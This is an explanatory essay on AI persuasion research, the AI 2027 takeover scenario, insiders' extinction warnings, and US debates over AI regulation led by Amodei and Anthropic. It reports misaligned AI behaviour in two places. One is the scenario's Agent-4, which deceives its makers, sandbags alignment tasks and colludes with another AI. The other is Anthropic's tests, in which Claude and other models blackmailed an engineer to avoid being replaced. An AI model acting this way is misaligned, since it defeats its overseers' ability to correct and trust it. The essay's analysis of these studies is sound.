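*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' attitudes to candidates in real elections. About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The American effect was larger than researchers usually find for campaign advertisements, though the scale measured attitudes rather than votes.

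These volunteers had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics. Most voters haven't, so a campaign would first have to get their attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen et al., 2025) takes this into account. It estimates that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for traditional methods, but that campaigns could still reach far more people with traditional methods.

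So Giansiracusa was wrong about what developers could build, and Harari, Harris and Raskin were right that fluent machines can shift political opinion. But a shift of a few points among people who volunteered for a conversation falls far short of their "master key to civilization." The link between persuasion and inaccuracy is better evidence for their view, because their main fear was that citizens would lose a shared picture of reality. Experiments like these cannot show what happens when millions of people consult the same few chatbots every day for years.

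### The chain in AI 2027

On May 15, 2025, the Times published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo by Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist who hosts one of its opinion podcasts. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Six weeks before the interview, he and four co-authors had published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. *AI 2027* describes how AI could lead to catastrophe, which Harari's essay did not explain when it gave a probability.

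1. **Automated coding.** OpenBrain trains its models to be good at AI research before anything else. In early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. By March 2027 it has a model that codes better than any human, runs 200,000 copies of it and makes progress four times as fast.
2. **Automated research.** By September 2027 a successor, Agent-4, is better than any human at the research itself, including the choice of experiments. Progress is now about 50 times as fast, so a year of it takes a week.
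3. **Superintelligence.** It arrives by the end of 2027.
4. **Hidden misalignment.** Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and for looking honest, and it has come to care about success more than about its makers' rules. OpenBrain sets it to work on aligning its own successor, and it plans to make the successor loyal to itself. Researchers get a clue when Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks after they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been spending effort on doing them badly.
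5. **The race.** China has stolen an earlier model and is only months behind, so everyone at OpenBrain who wants to stop has to explain why China will stop too.

The story then has two endings. In one, a small committee of company and government officials keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4's successor makes a deal with China's equally disloyal AI, and in 2030 the AIs kill humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and brings in outside researchers, who build new models that reason in plain English so that people can check them. Humans survive, and a few of them hold enormous power.

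The whole scenario is less likely than any one of its five steps. If each step had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The total risk from AI could be higher, since AI could also go wrong in ways the scenario leaves out. The steps would do as much damage in 2035 as in 2027.

Most of the speed comes from the first two steps, and simple arithmetic shows why the second matters so much. Suppose coding is half of a research project and AI does it 30 times as fast. The project still takes 0.5 + 0.5/30, or 52%, of the original time, so research is only 1.9 times as fast. If AI does 95% of the work at that speed, research is about 12 times as fast. An explosion therefore requires AI to do nearly all the work, including the parts that need good judgement, and there must be enough chips to run experiments without delay.

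### Slower, then faster

Kokotajlo's own best guess was already 2028 when the scenario came out. In November 2025 he said that events were running somewhat behind the scenario and that he now told people "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The following month his organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a new model that put fully automated coding about three years later than its earlier forecast. The main reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

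Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this whole account. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting those products adopted, and they think each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals and banks will be slow to adopt AI for good reason, since mistakes there have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, and think people can keep control with ordinary tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

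This is a strong argument about the economy, but it is weaker against *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the laboratory that builds automated research is the first to use it, so progress doesn't depend on adoption by institutions such as hospitals. To answer the scenario, Narayanan and Kapoor need to show that there are bottlenecks within research itself. These may well exist, as the arithmetic above suggests, but are harder to see from outside.

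In November 2025, the two camps published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, and that it would stop being one if companies built and deployed AI that could do everything humans can. They disagree about whether that is likely to happen soon.

A year later, the outside evaluator METR reviewed internal evidence from Anthropic. It estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models double the pace of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026. The two figures measure different things, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR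 had found most informative. Still, Kokotajlo's group had delayed its forecast a year earlier because it lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research, and that reason now looks weaker.

METR's finding makes it hard to dismiss the feedback loop as pure speculation, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor. Well-specified tasks are the easiest to automate, and the doubling could level off if the remaining tasks are hard to specify.

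### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew an enormous audience. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote in the thread that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, and he put the date at the end of the decade. He added that executives speak more mildly to the press than in private. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

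The percentages also returned, and reporters often list them together as if they measured the same thing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Evan Hubinger's over 10% within a decade, Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction and Dario Amodei's 25%. But Amodei was referring to things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives an expert median of 10% for a different outcome, an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That estimate assumes AI progresses rapidly up to 2030.

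Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, repeated Giansiracusa's complaint that such figures are not based on data. Her article also shows how easily the figures change when repeated, because she changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

Insiders' accounts of what they have seen are worth more than the percentages. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Those at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. The gap could reflect knowledge, since company researchers see unreleased models, or groupthink, since they work among people who expect a revolution.

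Many employees of leading AI companies now want help to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,386 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" in a post that Axios quoted in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Kokotajlo and his colleagues went further in 2026, proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040. Their plan depends on the same tools, which have yet to be built, because a country has little reason to stop if it cannot check whether its rivals have stopped.

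Opinion among researchers may be moving the same way. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

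## Who should make the rules for AI companies? Amodei's essay against the moratorium

On May 22, 2025, a week after the Kokotajlo interview appeared, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The provision, about 450 words long, would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and automated decision systems, except for laws that make AI easier to buy and use. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said she would have voted no had she known the ban was in it, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025).

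Supporters of the moratorium wanted to spare AI companies from having to follow different rules in each state. State legislators had filed more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it was hard to work out how to comply with 50 different sets of regulations. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas predicted that a patchwork of state laws would drive AI development abroad and make America lose the race with China. The concern has some merit, because a company that sells one model everywhere has to satisfy the strictest state or build separate versions. But the ban was much broader than this argument justified. Most of the AI laws that states had passed, by PolitiFact's count, covered particular uses in areas such as health care, elections and the courts. Wisconsin, for example, requires political advertisements to disclose AI-generated content, which doesn't slow the training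 of models.

Putting the moratorium in a budget bill also created a procedural problem. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out anything that isn't about the budget. Senate Republicans therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money, $500 million of it newly appropriated, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. They released that version on June 5, the day the Times published a guest essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposing the moratorium.

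### What Amodei proposed

Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", as Quartz reported. He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". If Congress blocked the states without a plan of its own, the country would have neither state rules nor a national policy.

Amodei wanted Congress to set a transparency standard. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* explains that developers of the most capable models would have to post on their websites how they test a model, what they do to reduce its risks and how they decide whether to release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies, but no federal law required them to continue. In the meantime, Amodei thought states could pass narrow disclosure rules that would give way once Congress acted. He objected that Congress wanted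 to remove state rules before setting a national one.

A year later, Amodei gave his reasons for starting with disclosure in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on his own website. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could easily have created a lot of paperwork and missed the real danger. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. Published evidence would later show legislators which risks to target. The weakness of this approach is that a company could publish alarming test results, release the model anyway and still comply with the rules.

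### The blackmail test

Amodei's essay opened with a test of Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's newest model. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by Willison, testers asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that they also prompted it to think about the long term. In 84% of runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

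Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the test "very contrived" in an interview for Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. He pointed out that nobody has to ask an AI system's permission to turn it off. He is right that the testers arranged the scene. They left Claude almost no other way to avoid replacement. When it had more options, it tended to prefer milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. His point about the off switch is weaker, because Claude was threatening the person who controlled it.

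The staged test showed that Anthropic's training had not removed Claude's willingness to blackmail. It cannot show how often Claude would do so in ordinary use, which also depends on how often a model faces a similar situation. Nobody knows that frequency, but if it were one deployment in a million, and the model resorted to blackmail 84% of the time, the overall rate would be below one in a million and a billion deployments would still produce 840 cases. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude Blackmail Research Shows a Bigger Agentic AI Risk*.

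Anthropic's follow-up study makes it harder to dismiss the result as a quirk of one model. It tested 16 leading models from several developers in similar situations, giving them only harmless business goals. beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces the main findings. Models from every developer turned to malicious behaviour at least some of the time when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goal. In another experiment, Anthropic told Claude to judge, before acting, whether it was in a test, and Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. One would expect the opposite if the model were just playing along with an obvious fiction.

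Amodei compared such tests to trials of aircraft in a wind tunnel. The comparison overstates what the tests can show, because engineers know how to calculate a full-size plane's behavior from a small model's, but there is no comparable theory for predicting an AI's behavior in a real office from its behavior in a staged one. The episode's stronger support for his proposal is that Anthropic chose to publish an embarrassing result, while a competitor with the same result could legally have kept it secret.

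### Whom would the rules protect?

The libertarian magazine Reason suspected Amodei's motives. It argued that an established company that calls for regulation may be trying to hinder its competitors, and that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry makes the rules meant to restrain it work in its favor.

The proposal would have cost Anthropic almost nothing, because Anthropic already published what the standard would require, but OpenAI and Google, its largest competitors, were in much the same position. The standard covered only the most capable models, so it would not apply to a start-up that builds an app on another company's model or trains a small one. The burden would fall on a newcomer rich enough to train one of the most capable models. California later applied the main duties of its own transparency law only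 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.4% of revenue from a company just above that threshold and 0.02% from a company with $10 billion. That gives the bigger company a small advantage, but it seems unlikely to keep anyone out of a business where training a single model can cost far more than $2 million.

Reason's critics had a stronger case about the states. Mittelsteadt thought 50 state transparency laws would be a burden and could even make models "less legible". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected that leading state proposals went well beyond disclosure, to audits and even criminal penalties. But Mittelsteadt called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go", so he and Amodei wanted much the same federal law and disagreed about what states should do until it passed.

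### Ninety-nine to one

The Senate removed the moratorium early on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. This was a defeat for Microsoft and Meta, which had made the measure a top priority, and for the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

The vote count overstates how much senators disliked the idea. Cruz had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the all-night session, and Blackburn helped lead the effort to remove the whole provision. Inside Privacy reports that Thom Tillis cast the only vote against removal, so Cruz himself voted for it. A handful of Republican opponents had been enough to defeat the provision because the Democrats were united and the Republican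 majority was slim.

The Markup (2025) reported that the Republican dissenters talked about deepfake videos, jobs and states' rights. Senator Maria Cantwell, who led the effort with Blackburn, cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Amodei had written about models that threaten people or help with cyberattacks, and nothing in the senators' stated reasons suggests that his essay changed any votes.

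### Three states and the next attempts to override them

California acted first, in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, which is close to what Amodei had asked Congress for. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Anthropic supported all three. The states had begun to copy one another, so state laws varied less than Cruz had feared, at least for the most advanced models.

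Some safety advocates thought SB 53 was too weak. Amodei defended it in a December 2026 post on X, which Ifeng's *Anthropic CEO Amodei Will Personally Push for US AI Guardrails* (2026) carries in Chinese. He wrote that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, but that the bill's author had to compromise to keep at least one other large AI company neutral. He also called the Illinois law the strongest in the country.

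The federal government kept trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the plan explained how to override state law in far more detail than how to measure danger or who would measure it.

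The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, was a better proposal. It would override the three state laws and, in their place, require outside evaluators to assess the leading companies. A year earlier, Obernolte, a California Republican, had called a large collection of state laws "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI."

### Amodei goes beyond transparency

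By then Amodei had decided that disclosure was no longer enough. In his June 2026 essay he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, had shown that the risks had arrived. He wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. Outside experts would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

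Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published under the same title, said Congress should override the states only if it passed a law at least as strong as the framework. Even then, it said, the override should be "surgical" and leave subjects such as child safety to the states.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would again accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The accusation has more force here than it did against the 2025 essay, because mandatory tests cost more than publishing a web page and can delay a release. They would most burden developers who let anyone download their models. A regulator would have reason to be much stricter with these models before release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company can withdraw one that runs only on its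 own computers. Yann LeCun had raised this fear in November 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a post in which he accused people who wanted "regulatory capture" of using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence". Meta had released such models itself, so his employer also had an interest.

Dave Karpf distrusted Amodei for a different reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself. Amodei has expressed a similar concern. When Anderson Cooper asked him on *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," and said that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions. But a company that says it has no right to decide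 can still have a great deal of influence over the law.

### The leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The table compares the draft with earlier proposals by Amodei and Anthropic.

| | Guest essay, June 2025 | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Not proposed | By a government agency, or by private bodies it authorises and inspects | By evaluators who register but certify themselves |
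| Blocking a model | Not proposed | The government can block a model that poses unacceptable risks | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| State law | States can require disclosure until Congress acts | Congress overrides it only with a law at least as strong as the framework | Congress overrides state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the court could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on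 the result.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act but liked its rules on company security. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer and the public, but did not mention the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were.

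The override alone does not contradict the 2025 essay, in which Amodei said that state disclosure rules should give way to a national standard, because the draft contained one. But the override fits his reasoning much less well. He had opposed the moratorium because ten years was too long to freeze the rules for such a fast-moving technology, and the draft froze them with no end date. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, and it stopped the states from making up for this with rules of their own. Only Congress could have updated the rules, and Amodei had complained in June about how slowly Congress moves. The draft also failed Anthropic's own test for overriding state law, because evaluators who certify themselves are weaker than those the government authorises and inspects.

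Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave the company's first answer, saying that the draft put part of the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out other things the company wanted. The damage thresholds came from California law. He conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states could still set standards for evaluators and make rules about a company's ability to shut down its models. He also said that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that some AI accidents would be irreversible, so officials must be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

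In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes. He wrote that the override was too broad and that his staff should not have made a fragment look like a finished bill. He said he had not read the text because the company was not seriously trying to get it passed. This is a slightly awkward defence, since members of Congress had received it as an example of what Anthropic wanted.

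He also defended the role of the courts. In his experience, an agency that can block anything at will often lacks a disciplined procedure and ends up more lenient, while having to justify its decisions to a judge makes an agency more rigorous. He may be right about agencies, but this is an argument for judicial review, which can come after an emergency order. It doesn't explain why the court should have to weigh only the harm of blocking.

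Amodei has since promised to support stronger rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed laws built on five principles, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. In the December post he added that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states may build on. State disclosure rules could then remain in force after Congress had acted, which gives states more room than his guest essay did. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), and Amodei expects months of intense work on AI legislation, which will test his promise.
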